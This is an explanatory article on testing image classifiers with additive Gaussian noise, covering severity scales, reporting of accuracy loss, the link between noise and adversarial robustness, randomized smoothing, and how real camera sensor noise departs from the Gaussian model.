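# Testing the robustness of vision models beyond additive Gaussian noise

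## What is a corruption test?

A corruption test measures how well an image model copes with damaged pictures. The tester takes photographs with known labels, alters them in some fixed way, and compares the model's accuracy before and after, using the same labels. A corruption is a change to an image that the tester chooses without reference to the model and that should not affect the correct label. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) traces such damage to sensor errors and difficult shooting conditions. For example, sensors produce noise in low light, moving objects blur, and compression discards detail. Image models often struggle with this damage, though people cope with most of it fairly well. The simplest test is to add random noise to every pixel and count the model's mistakes.

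### Images and models

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the red, green and blue channels. Each number is usually an eight-bit integer from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a corrupted version of ImageNet that stores each picture as a 224 × 224 × 3 array of these integers (150,528 in total) with a class label. Researchers normally divide the integers by 255 before doing arithmetic, so black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

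A classifier is a function f that takes these numbers, computes a score for every class, and returns the class with the highest score as its predicted label. In training, an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until the predicted labels mostly match the labels on the training images. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on images that the developers kept out of training.

A few types of model come up often. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters across the image. Its shortcut connections make it practical to stack many layers (ResNet-50 has fifty). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify images without a fixed list of classes. *Assessing Visually-Continuous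 Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave CLIP the words "a picture of" followed by each class name and compared the matches. A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images and text and answers in text.

### Gaussian noise on six pixels

Additive Gaussian noise has a one-line definition:

x′ = clip(x + n), n ~ N(0, σ²)

Here x is the image, with values from 0 to 1, and n is an array of the same shape whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and σ, and about 95% between −2σ and 2σ. The clip operation replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The software library YAMLE includes a copy of the code behind ImageNet-C, the best-known suite of corruptions. The noise function in that code follows the same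 steps: divide by 255, add the draws, clip, and multiply by 255. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) also rounds the result to eight bits, as an image file would require.

Take a patch of six grey pixels and set σ = 0.1, which is 25.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. One set of draws might go like this:

| Stored value | x | n | x + n | After clipping | New stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.08 | −0.080 | 0.000 | 0 |
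| 10 | 0.039 | +0.05 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 23 |
| 128 | 0.502 | −0.13 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 95 |
| 128 | 0.502 | +0.07 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 146 |
| 245 | 0.961 | +0.11 | 1.071 | 1.000 | 255 |
| 255 | 1.000 | −0.04 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 245 |

The two mid-grey pixels started out identical and now differ by 51 steps. The black pixel has not changed, because its draw was negative and a pixel cannot be darker than black.

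Noisy pixel values are clipped because values outside the legal range would be "trivial to detect as corrupted" (*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, 2023). But clipping also changes the noise. For a pure black pixel, the negative half of the draws is clipped to zero, so the average result is σ/√(2π), or about 0.04 at σ = 0.1. On a 0–255 scale, blacks become about ten steps too bright and whites about ten steps too dark, and the spread at either end shrinks from 0.1 to roughly 0.06. Clipping rarely affects a mid-grey pixel at σ = 0.1, since only a draw of five standard deviations would take it to black or white. At σ = 0.38, nearly one mid-grey pixel in five reaches one of those limits. The noise that reaches the model is therefore not quite Gaussian, and a night scene gets weaker noise than a foggy one at the same σ.

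### Severity

The strength setting of a corruption is its severity. For Gaussian noise that means σ, and somebody has to pick the values. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, settled on five levels per corruption. In the code, σ also depends on the size of the picture:

| Image side in pixels | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
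|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or more | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 32 or fewer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Severity 5 noise on a 32-pixel image is therefore weaker than severity 2 noise on a full-sized one. Severity scales also differ between papers, so a severity number means little without its σ. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses three levels, with σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as mild, moderate and strong, so its "moderate" noise is stronger than ImageNet-C's severity 4. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also uses three levels, for 42 corruptions, and adds seven transforms with no strength setting. Cohen and Gilmore extend the usual five levels to nine, the last of which is pure noise.

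The same setting can damage some pictures more than others. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, give the example of brightening, which makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Shen and colleagues therefore grade the damage instead of the setting. They use a formula for perceived image quality to place each altered picture on a scale from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (everything lost), then average accuracy over the whole scale. They found a wider gap between people and the models of 2024 than tests at fixed levels had shown.

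### When the label does not survive

The scoring assumes that the corrupted image has the same correct label as the clean one, an assumption stated explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). This clearly holds for light noise on a photograph of a dog, but it can fail for other changes. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, which is why *Image Augmentation Techniques for Mammogram Analysis* treats rotation as probably safe for ImageNet photographs and unsafe for digits.

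The chance that Gaussian noise makes an image unrecognisable rises gradually with σ. It is usually negligible but never zero, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, Gaussian perturbations are certain to violate the assumption that the object stays recognisable. In practice, the problem starts at high severity. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) dropped level 5 of ImageNet-C from its experiments because it often hid the object. If so, some errors at level 5 are on images where the object can't be recognised, and 100% accuracy is not a reasonable target at that level.

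Limiting the size of a change does not guarantee that an image keeps its class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with the same largest change to any pixel value, 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation all leave a recognisable rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns the picture into one of a different class.

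Hu and colleagues estimated severity limits from experiments with about 2,000 participants. Their rule is that a change which does not affect a human's decision should not affect the machine's either. For artificial frost, the model's accuracy should hold up as long as the visual change is at most 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale like the one Shen and colleagues later used. Such experiments are a better basis for a severity limit than an author's own judgment, but the 0.84 figure comes from one task, recognising cars, and another task would need its own experiment.

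### Reporting the loss

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% correct on clean images to 75% on altered ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first model looks more robust because it loses less accuracy, both in percentage points (5 versus 14) and relative to its accuracy on clean images (about 6% versus 16%). But the second still gets more of the altered images right, so it is probably the better choice for a bad camera.

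The two ways of counting can also rank drops differently. A drop from 90% to 80% is larger in points than a drop from 40% to 32% (10 against 8), but smaller as a share of the model's clean accuracy (a ninth against a fifth). Papers also write "5%" when they mean 5 points, as Taori and colleagues do in their example, so it is safest to ask for both the clean and the corrupted accuracy. Summary scores add a further comparison. ImageNet-C's score divides a model's errors by those of a reference model. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed, subtracts the accuracy that a model's clean score would predict.

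When the images have no labels, Shen and colleagues count how often the prediction stays the same after the corruption. This measures only stability, so a model that calls a cat a dog both before and after the corruption still passes.

### Average case, worst case, new photographs

"Robust" can refer to quite different things, and a corruption test addresses one of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

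E_{c~C} [ P_{(x,y)~D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

A corruption test measures how often a classifier f correctly predicts the label y of an image x after the image has been corrupted. The image is drawn from the ordinary distribution D, and the corruption c is drawn from a set C. The result depends heavily on C. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the corruptions weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world, whereas a test that uses only Gaussian noise puts all the weight on one corruption.

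Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding accuracy as

min_{‖δ‖ₚ < b} P_{(x,y)~D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ₚ a measure of its size and b a small budget. Taken literally, this formula looks for a single δ to add to every image, since the minimum stands outside the probability. Attackers usually compute a new δ for each picture, and the definition in Muthukumar and colleagues fits that better:

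P_{(x,y)~D} ( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ b )

This difference can change the result. Suppose the model classifies two images correctly, but each image has one perturbation within the budget that makes the model misclassify it and not the other. If no other perturbation within the budget causes an error, the first formula gives 50% and the second gives zero.

Ford and colleagues calculate how far apart the average and worst cases can be for a linear model, one with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, on images of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves such an image a distance of about σ√3072 ≈ 5.54. If the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest mistake is only 0.23 from the clean image. A change less than a twentieth the size of the noise can therefore cause an error if it is in the right direction.

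Unaltered photographs can also differ from the training images. Taori and colleagues call this natural distribution shift, as opposed to the synthetic kind that testers create by modifying images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by closely following the original collection procedure, yet accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%. Such tests are closer to what a deployed model will encounter, but they offer less control. Wang and colleagues point out that every image in a corruption benchmark has a clean original, so the loss of accuracy can be attributed to the corruption; new photographs differ in many ways at once. Papers also use different terminology. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), for example, classifies weather and lighting as distribution shift and treats noisy inputs separately.

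### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Cropping and mirroring are routine, and noise can be added too. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise whose strength, σ, was drawn at random between zero and a chosen limit. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a single σ of about 0.5 worked best for a ResNet-50. The altered images must also still match their labels. *Data Augmentation in Classification and Segmentation* warns against flipping letters or digits, because the model would then learn from wrong labels.

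Augmentation makes any corruption score harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained on the same corruption that the test uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and ask researchers to disclose it if they do. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise. But uniform noise is similar to Gaussian noise, so training on it can prepare a model well for the noise part of the test while staying within the rules.

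## Why did additive Gaussian noise become the default?

No single paper seems to have made Gaussian noise the standard robustness test for image classifiers. It was convenient, image-denoising researchers had used it for years, and theorists found that it is closely connected to adversarial perturbations. Some authors state their reasons for choosing it, but for others we have to infer them from what they did.

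### Convenience

Additive Gaussian noise has one parameter, σ, and takes one line of code to add. Testers can apply it to any set of images without knowing anything about the camera or the scene. They can raise σ smoothly to take the noise from invisible to overwhelming, and another laboratory that uses the same σ on the same images runs statistically the same test. These conveniences probably made Gaussian noise the default, though this is an inference.

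Ford and colleagues do note one practical advantage, that a tester can measure accuracy in noise just by sampling. With 1,000 noisy copies of an image, a tester can estimate an error rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Finding the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works, and a tester would have to solve it again for every image.

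Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, justify additive Gaussian noise as realistic. They point out that electronic noise is common in camera sensors, and they appeal to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent disturbances is roughly normal whatever the distribution of each. The theorem is a good reason to expect a bell curve at a single pixel, but it doesn't justify the usual formula's assumptions that σ is the same at every pixel and that noise at neighbouring pixels is independent.

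### The denoising tradition

Denoising means recovering a clean picture from a noisy one. To score a denoising method, researchers compare its output with the clean picture, but it is hard to know what that picture should be for a real noisy photograph. They can avoid this problem by adding artificial noise to a clean photograph and comparing the output with the original. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, describe independent Gaussian noise as the traditional choice for this, and say that researchers used real noisy photographs only for visual inspection, if at all.

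"Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs" found that tests on artificial Gaussian noise had misled researchers about which denoising methods work best on real photographs. It used photographs of 50 scenes taken with four consumer cameras, pairing each noisy shot with a nearly noise-free one of the same scene. Several newer methods had beaten an older one, BM3D, on artificial Gaussian noise, but BM3D beat them on the real photographs.

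The history of Gaussian noise in denoising is well documented. It is plausible that people who test classifiers adopted it from there, because a classification test also needs a known correct answer (the label of the clean image). But this is an inference, and the early classification papers give a different reason for using it.

### Early comparisons with people

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on degraded natural images. They said they included noise because cheap camera sensors produce it, and they modelled it as Gaussian. They tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, using blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 10 to 100 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.04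 to 0.39 on a 0–1 scale. ImageNet-C later used almost the same maximum, 0.38.

Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. With noise at σ = 90 (about 0.35), the networks averaged less than 20% accuracy. Compression hardly mattered until the quality setting was very low. Dodge and Karam say people can still easily recognise the pictures at that noise level, but this was their own impression, as the study had no human participants.

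A year later, Dodge and Karam (2017) added human participants. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, they recruited 15 people online to sort photographs into ten dog breeds. They dropped one who scored 8% on clean pictures, where the average was 92.9%. The noise now ranged from σ = 40 to σ = 200 (0.16 to 0.78 on a 0–1 pixel scale), because people in a pilot had still done well at σ = 100. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion and came back at a weaker level only if the person got it wrong, so nobody could recognise a picture from having seen a clearer version. They tested the networks the same way.

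People did better than all three networks on both noise and blur, even after Dodge and Karam retrained the networks on distorted pictures. But Dodge and Karam had only 25 training pictures per breed, which is too few to show what a network can learn about noise. Ford and colleagues later trained a network on the whole of ImageNet with added noise, and it scored 65.2% on test images at σ = 0.4, against 74.2% on clean ones. This drop is much smaller than the one Dodge and Karam found, though Ford and colleagues did not compare their network with people.

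Other studies comparing networks with people used different kinds of noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used uniform noise, where every value within a fixed range is equally likely. As the noise grew, the three networks it tested put more and more pictures into a few categories, which Dodge and Karam had also seen with Gaussian noise. One suggested explanation is that people see noise as a layer in front of the picture, while a network treats it as part of the object's texture. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) used uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. At one level of uniform noise, people were 75% correct and a ResNet-50 was less than 10% correct, after the researchers had adjusted its outputs to spread over the categories as human answers do.

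Uniform noise would have shown just as well that people handle noise better than networks, but Gaussian noise is also attractive because its mathematics is unusually simple.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier. Suppose its decision boundary is at distance d from a clean image x, and let u be the unit vector pointing from x to the nearest point on the boundary. Adding noise n causes an error exactly when it moves the image more than d in that direction, which means u·n > d.

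The quantity u·n is a weighted sum of independent normal draws. Because u has length 1, this sum is itself normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Then the error rate μ is

μ = P(u·n > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which at σ = 0.1 gives the distance of 0.23 from the earlier example. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. It affects only the length of the noise, about σ√N for an image of N numbers:

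| Numbers in the image | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

When an input has three numbers, the noise typically moves it less than the distance to the boundary. When it has 150,528, the noise moves it much farther than that distance, yet 99% of noisy copies stay on the correct side because almost none of the movement is toward the boundary. An attacker can direct all of the movement toward it.

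The boundary moves away slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that a linear model that withstands every change of length 5 would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ even in very strong noise (σ = 0.6), which is too low for any test by sampling to confirm.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, had already shown that for a typical linear classifier, random noise has to be roughly √N times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it causes errors at a given rate. Their result also covers classifiers whose boundary is only approximately flat near the image, and several kinds of uniform noise, so the broad argument does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Gaussian noise gives an exact formula, while the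 other cases give bounds with constants in them.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

The boundary of a neural network is curved, so Ford and colleagues checked this experimentally. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's error. They tested networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Some networks had ordinary training, others were trained on noise, and one was trained on adversarial perturbations.

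Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, and its errors were somewhat farther away than predicted. The search can miss errors, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

The formula can give a good estimate of the distance to the nearest error of one class and still badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. In one of their examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur).

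A second result needs no assumption about the boundary at all. It is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. Take any set E of wrongly classified images, of any shape, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in it. Then for every distance ε,

P( a noisy copy is within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

Setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half. So if μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same expression as before. A flat boundary gives equality, and every other shape puts the errors at least as close. For any model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

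This hard limit applies to the distance between noisy images and errors, not to the distance between the clean image and an error. Five networks came close to the limit when Ford and colleagues measured them with 1,000 noisy copies per image. A network near the limit can push errors further from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

The noise test is therefore also useful for checking defences against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues ran it on several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had only made errors harder for an attacker's search to find. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have given early reason to doubt them.

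The check can fail, though. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained model resisted small perturbations but scored 78.2% in noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It seems to have learned to round grey pixels to black or white, which protects against small changes but means the flat-boundary picture no longer describes the model.

### Randomized smoothing

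The same formula can also provide a guarantee. The method is randomized smoothing, and the standard reference for the Gaussian version is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on every copy and count the answers.
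3. Return the most common answer, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Suppose f answers "dog" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Now an attacker changes the image by δ. The share of "dog" answers may fall, and the question is how far. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, for which the share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as

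‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Within that radius, no change of any kind can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 the radius is 0.23, the number from the linear example again. There it was the distance to a linear model's nearest error, and here it is a distance within which the smoothed version of any model keeps its answer. If the tester also has an upper limit p_B on the share of the runner-up class, and writes p_A for the share of the winner, the radius becomes

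R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The derivation relies on the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. The probability density of the noise depends only on its length, so all directions are alike and the guarantee depends only on the length of δ. Independent uniform noise lacks this symmetry because it fills a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards its faces. The Gaussian is the only rotationally symmetric distribution with independent draws at each pixel, which is probably the best mathematical reason for preferring it. Still, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines the guarantee for a general smoothing distribution and notes that the noise need not be Gaussian.

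In practice, the tester doesn't know p exactly, so they estimate it from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, but the number of copies limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies agree, the largest radius at 99.9% confidence is about 2.5σ. Raising this to about 3.8σ takes 100,000 copies and a hundred times the computation.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to f, and it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, even if that prediction is wrong. It also covers only changes of small Euclidean length, which excludes most everyday corruptions. For example, brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 is hard to see, but the change has length 3.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is only 1.16, so the certificate does not cover that brightening. A rotation or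 a blur usually produces an even larger change.

Randomized smoothing probably helped entrench Gaussian noise, although this too is an inference. A large certified radius requires a base classifier that is accurate under Gaussian noise, so anyone who wants certificates has a reason to train and test with it.

### A test of 1,174 models

Researchers still use Gaussian noise as a default. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim and colleagues added it to ImageNet pictures and tested all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a widely used software library. They drew σ between 0.2 and 0.44, from just above ImageNet-C's severity 3 to beyond severity 5. They used a single corruption because a mixture of blur, brightness and noise would make it harder to trace an effect to one design choice. The preprint's title included "robust models", while the title of the version at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning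 conference, ends with "Against Gaussian Noise".

They ranked the models by accuracy before and after adding noise and looked for designs that moved up. Four patterns emerged, which they followed up with training experiments on smaller datasets:

| Favoured design | Accuracy, clean → noisy | Alternative | Accuracy, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 32 pixels | 74.9% → 58.4% | Patches of 16 pixels | 79.2% → 62.2% |
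| Input of 224 × 224 pixels | 81.8% → 60.9% | Input of 384 × 384 pixels | 84.2% → 54.9% |
| Average pooling | noisy only: 43.1% | Max pooling | noisy only: 27.3% |
| Transformer trained on labelled images | 84.5% → 71.2% | Transformer from CLIP | 85.3% → 67.1% |

The pooling row comes from ResNet-50s trained to recognise aircraft, and the other rows come from vision transformers on ImageNet. Pooling replaces a small window of values in a network with their average or maximum.

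The evidence for the patch-size pattern is weaker than it looks from the ranks. The model with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th, the largest gain that Kim and colleagues report. But noise lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points, almost as much as the 16.9 points lost by the model with 16-pixel patches, which was still more accurate on the noisy pictures. A model that starts near the bottom of the list has more places to gain. The evidence for small inputs is stronger, at least in this example, because the model with 224-pixel inputs overtook the larger-input model it was compared with.

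Kim and colleagues explain the first two patterns by low-pass filtering, which keeps the broad shading in an image and removes fine detail. Independent noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, whereas most of the contrast in a photograph is at low frequencies. Averaging a block of k × k pixels therefore leaves the shading largely intact but cuts the noise variance from σ² to σ²/k². Doubling the block width from 16 to 32 pixels cuts the remaining noise energy to a quarter. Kim and colleagues also prove that the noise energy falls at least as fast as 1/k² for any first-layer filter that suppresses high frequencies strongly enough. Shrinking a picture also averages neighbouring pixels, if the software smooths it properly first. Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel, but only if the noise was present before the picture was shrunk.

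Whether trained networks meet the condition is less certain. Kim and colleagues checked it with averaging filters and Gaussian blurs, which are low-pass by design, but a trained network's filters can take many forms. In their controlled experiments with ResNet-50, larger first-layer filters and smaller inputs gave higher accuracy on noisy images, which supports the pattern.

Average pooling over four noisy values reduces the noise variance to a quarter of that of one value and adds no bias. Max pooling tends to select the value that the noise has raised most. When the four clean values are equal, the maximum is too high by 1.03σ on average, and its mean squared error is 1.55σ², compared with 0.25σ² for the average.

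Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to noise to a preprocessing step that subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another. CLIP divides by about 0.26 and many other transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches CLIP's network. When the researchers retrained one CLIP model on pet photographs using the other transformers' constants, its accuracy on noisy images rose from 54.0% to 75.6%.

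The scaling can't be the full explanation, though, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges the picture's contrast as much as the noise. The same change of constants also made little difference to a transformer trained on labelled images, which went from 88.2% to 89.2%. Something about CLIP's weights makes them unusually sensitive to the choice of constants. Swapping in parts of another model's weights recovered only some of the loss.

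Recent work on vision-language models also uses Gaussian noise as a main robustness test. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher et al., 2026) speeds up these models by discarding most of the tokens, the pieces into which a model divides an image. The paper calls Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise "two canonical families" and bases its main robustness tables on them, with additional tests of brightness, contrast and masked regions. Its σ goes up to 3.0 on a 0-to-1 scale, which after clipping would turn about 87% of the values in a mid-grey area fully dark or fully bright. It describes σ = 1 as "clearly visible grain", which sounds far milder than the noise its formula would produce, so its severities are hard to compare with those in other papers.

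*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how these models return to the image while reasoning, uses Gaussian noise as only one of five disturbances, alongside JPEG compression, missing patches, distracting patches and reworded questions. Missing patches were the hardest case.

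## How does noise from a real camera differ?

Additive Gaussian noise has the same spread at every pixel, is independent between neighbouring pixels, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. None of these properties holds exactly for the noise in a photograph, and each fails at particular stages between the lens and the finished file.

### From light to numbers

Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so a pixel that collects 100 photons on average might collect 93 in one exposure and 108 in the next. This variation is called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is 10 for a pixel that averages 100 photons and 100 for one that averages 10,000. Brighter pixels have more noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to their signal, so Gaussian noise with a constant σ can't match it. In very dim light,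 the distribution also loses the symmetry of a Gaussian because the count can't fall below zero. A pixel that averages one photon collects none 37% of the time.

The camera's electronics add read noise, which is present even with the lens cap on. The usual model is a Gaussian with constant variance, so the standard test represents read noise better than it represents other parts of camera noise.

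Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, put all the sources into one equation for the number D that a sensor records at a pixel:

D = (K_a(I + N_p + N_1) + N_2 + N_q) K_d

I is the expected number of photons, and N_p is the shot noise. K_a is the analogue gain, which a photographer raises by choosing a higher ISO setting, and K_d is the digital gain applied later. N_1 is electronic noise added before the analogue gain, N_2 is electronic noise added between the two gains, and N_q is rounding error.

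Some electronic noise forms patterns. Whole rows or columns can come out slightly too bright, and fixed-pattern noise repeats in every shot. This noise is not independent across pixels, because the error at one pixel helps to predict the error at the next. *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (Bhatt and Kaiser, 2025) found that fixed patterns hardly matter in modern sensors but can matter in near darkness.

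Zhang and colleagues found that the spatial pattern of camera noise matters more for training denoising networks at low exposure than at normal exposure. They trained the networks on noise copied from dark frames, which are pictures taken in a completely dark room, and scored them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, measured in decibels (dB), so 3 dB more means half the squared error. On pictures with 1/200 of the normal exposure, copying the noise pixel by pixel, which destroys any pattern, gave 42.57 dB. Copying whole patches aligned with the sensor's colour filters gave 44.36 dB. At normal exposure the two methods differed by 0.01 dB.

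The camera then rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels. If the levels are q apart, the error is roughly uniform between −q/2 and q/2, with a standard deviation of q/√12, or about 0.00002 of the full range for a 14-bit file and 0.001 for an 8-bit one. Rounding error isn't Gaussian, but it is usually too small to matter, except again in near darkness. At 1/200 of normal exposure, Zhang and colleagues lost between 0.9 and 3.1 dB when they rounded the signal-independent noise of two statistical models to 14 bits.

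### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Shot noise and read noise together give the standard model for RAW images, the sensor's data before the camera turns them into a picture. Let x be the noise-free value, from 0 to 1, and suppose each photon raises the recorded value by a. The pixel then expects x/a photons, and the variance of the count is also x/a. Converting the count back to a pixel value multiplies the variance by a², which leaves ax. Read noise adds a constant b, so

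variance = a·x + b

When a pixel's expected count is more than a few dozen photons, the Poisson distribution is close to normal, so a tester can draw the noise from N(0, ax + b). *RPG-VST* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with separate values of a and b for each of the sensor's four colour planes (red, blue and two greens).

If a = 0.001 and b = 0.00001, full brightness corresponds to 1,000 photons, which is a noisy exposure. For comparison, Plötz and Roth give a ≈ 0.00002, or about 50,000 photons, for a full-frame Sony camera at its lowest ISO setting.

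| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free value x | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Expected photons | 40 | 810 |
| Variance from shot noise (ax) | 0.00004 | 0.00081 |
| Variance from read noise (b) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Standard deviation | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Value divided by standard deviation | 5.7 | 28 |

The bright pixel has four times as much noise as the dark one, but it looks cleaner because its signal is twenty times as strong. Below x = b/a = 0.01, read noise accounts for most of the variance, which is nearly constant, so the constant-σ assumption works best in the deep shadows of a RAW file.

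### From RAW data to a finished picture

A camera's image signal processor turns the RAW data into a viewable picture, and nearly every step changes the noise. Denoising often comes early; *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) treats it as an important first module. A denoiser usually smooths flat areas more than textured ones, so the remaining noise depends on what is in the picture. Bhatt and Kaiser found this dependence even in RAW files from an iPhone 11 Pro. Photographs of a blank board came out smooth, while similar flat areas in a picture with texture elsewhere were visibly noisy at the same settings, a difference that a formula based on brightness alone can't reproduce.

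The next step is demosaicing. Each pixel on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor has to fill in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. A simple method averages the four nearest values. If those have independent noise with variance σ², the filled-in value has variance σ²/4 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the four. The noise is no longer independent between pixels, so the grain spreads over several of them. Colour correction then mixes the three channels, which carries an error in one colour into the others.

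Gamma correction raises each value to a power of about 1/2.2, which brightens the shadows. It multiplies small errors by the slope of that curve, (1/2.2)·x^(1/2.2 − 1). For the dark pixel in the example, the slope is 2.63, so noise of 0.007 becomes 0.019. For the bright pixel, it is 0.51, so noise of 0.029 becomes 0.015. The dark pixel is now noisier than the bright one, the reverse of the RAW file. The noise is also no longer symmetric, because the curve bends. An error of two standard deviations raises the dark pixel by 0.034 or lowers it by 0.042.

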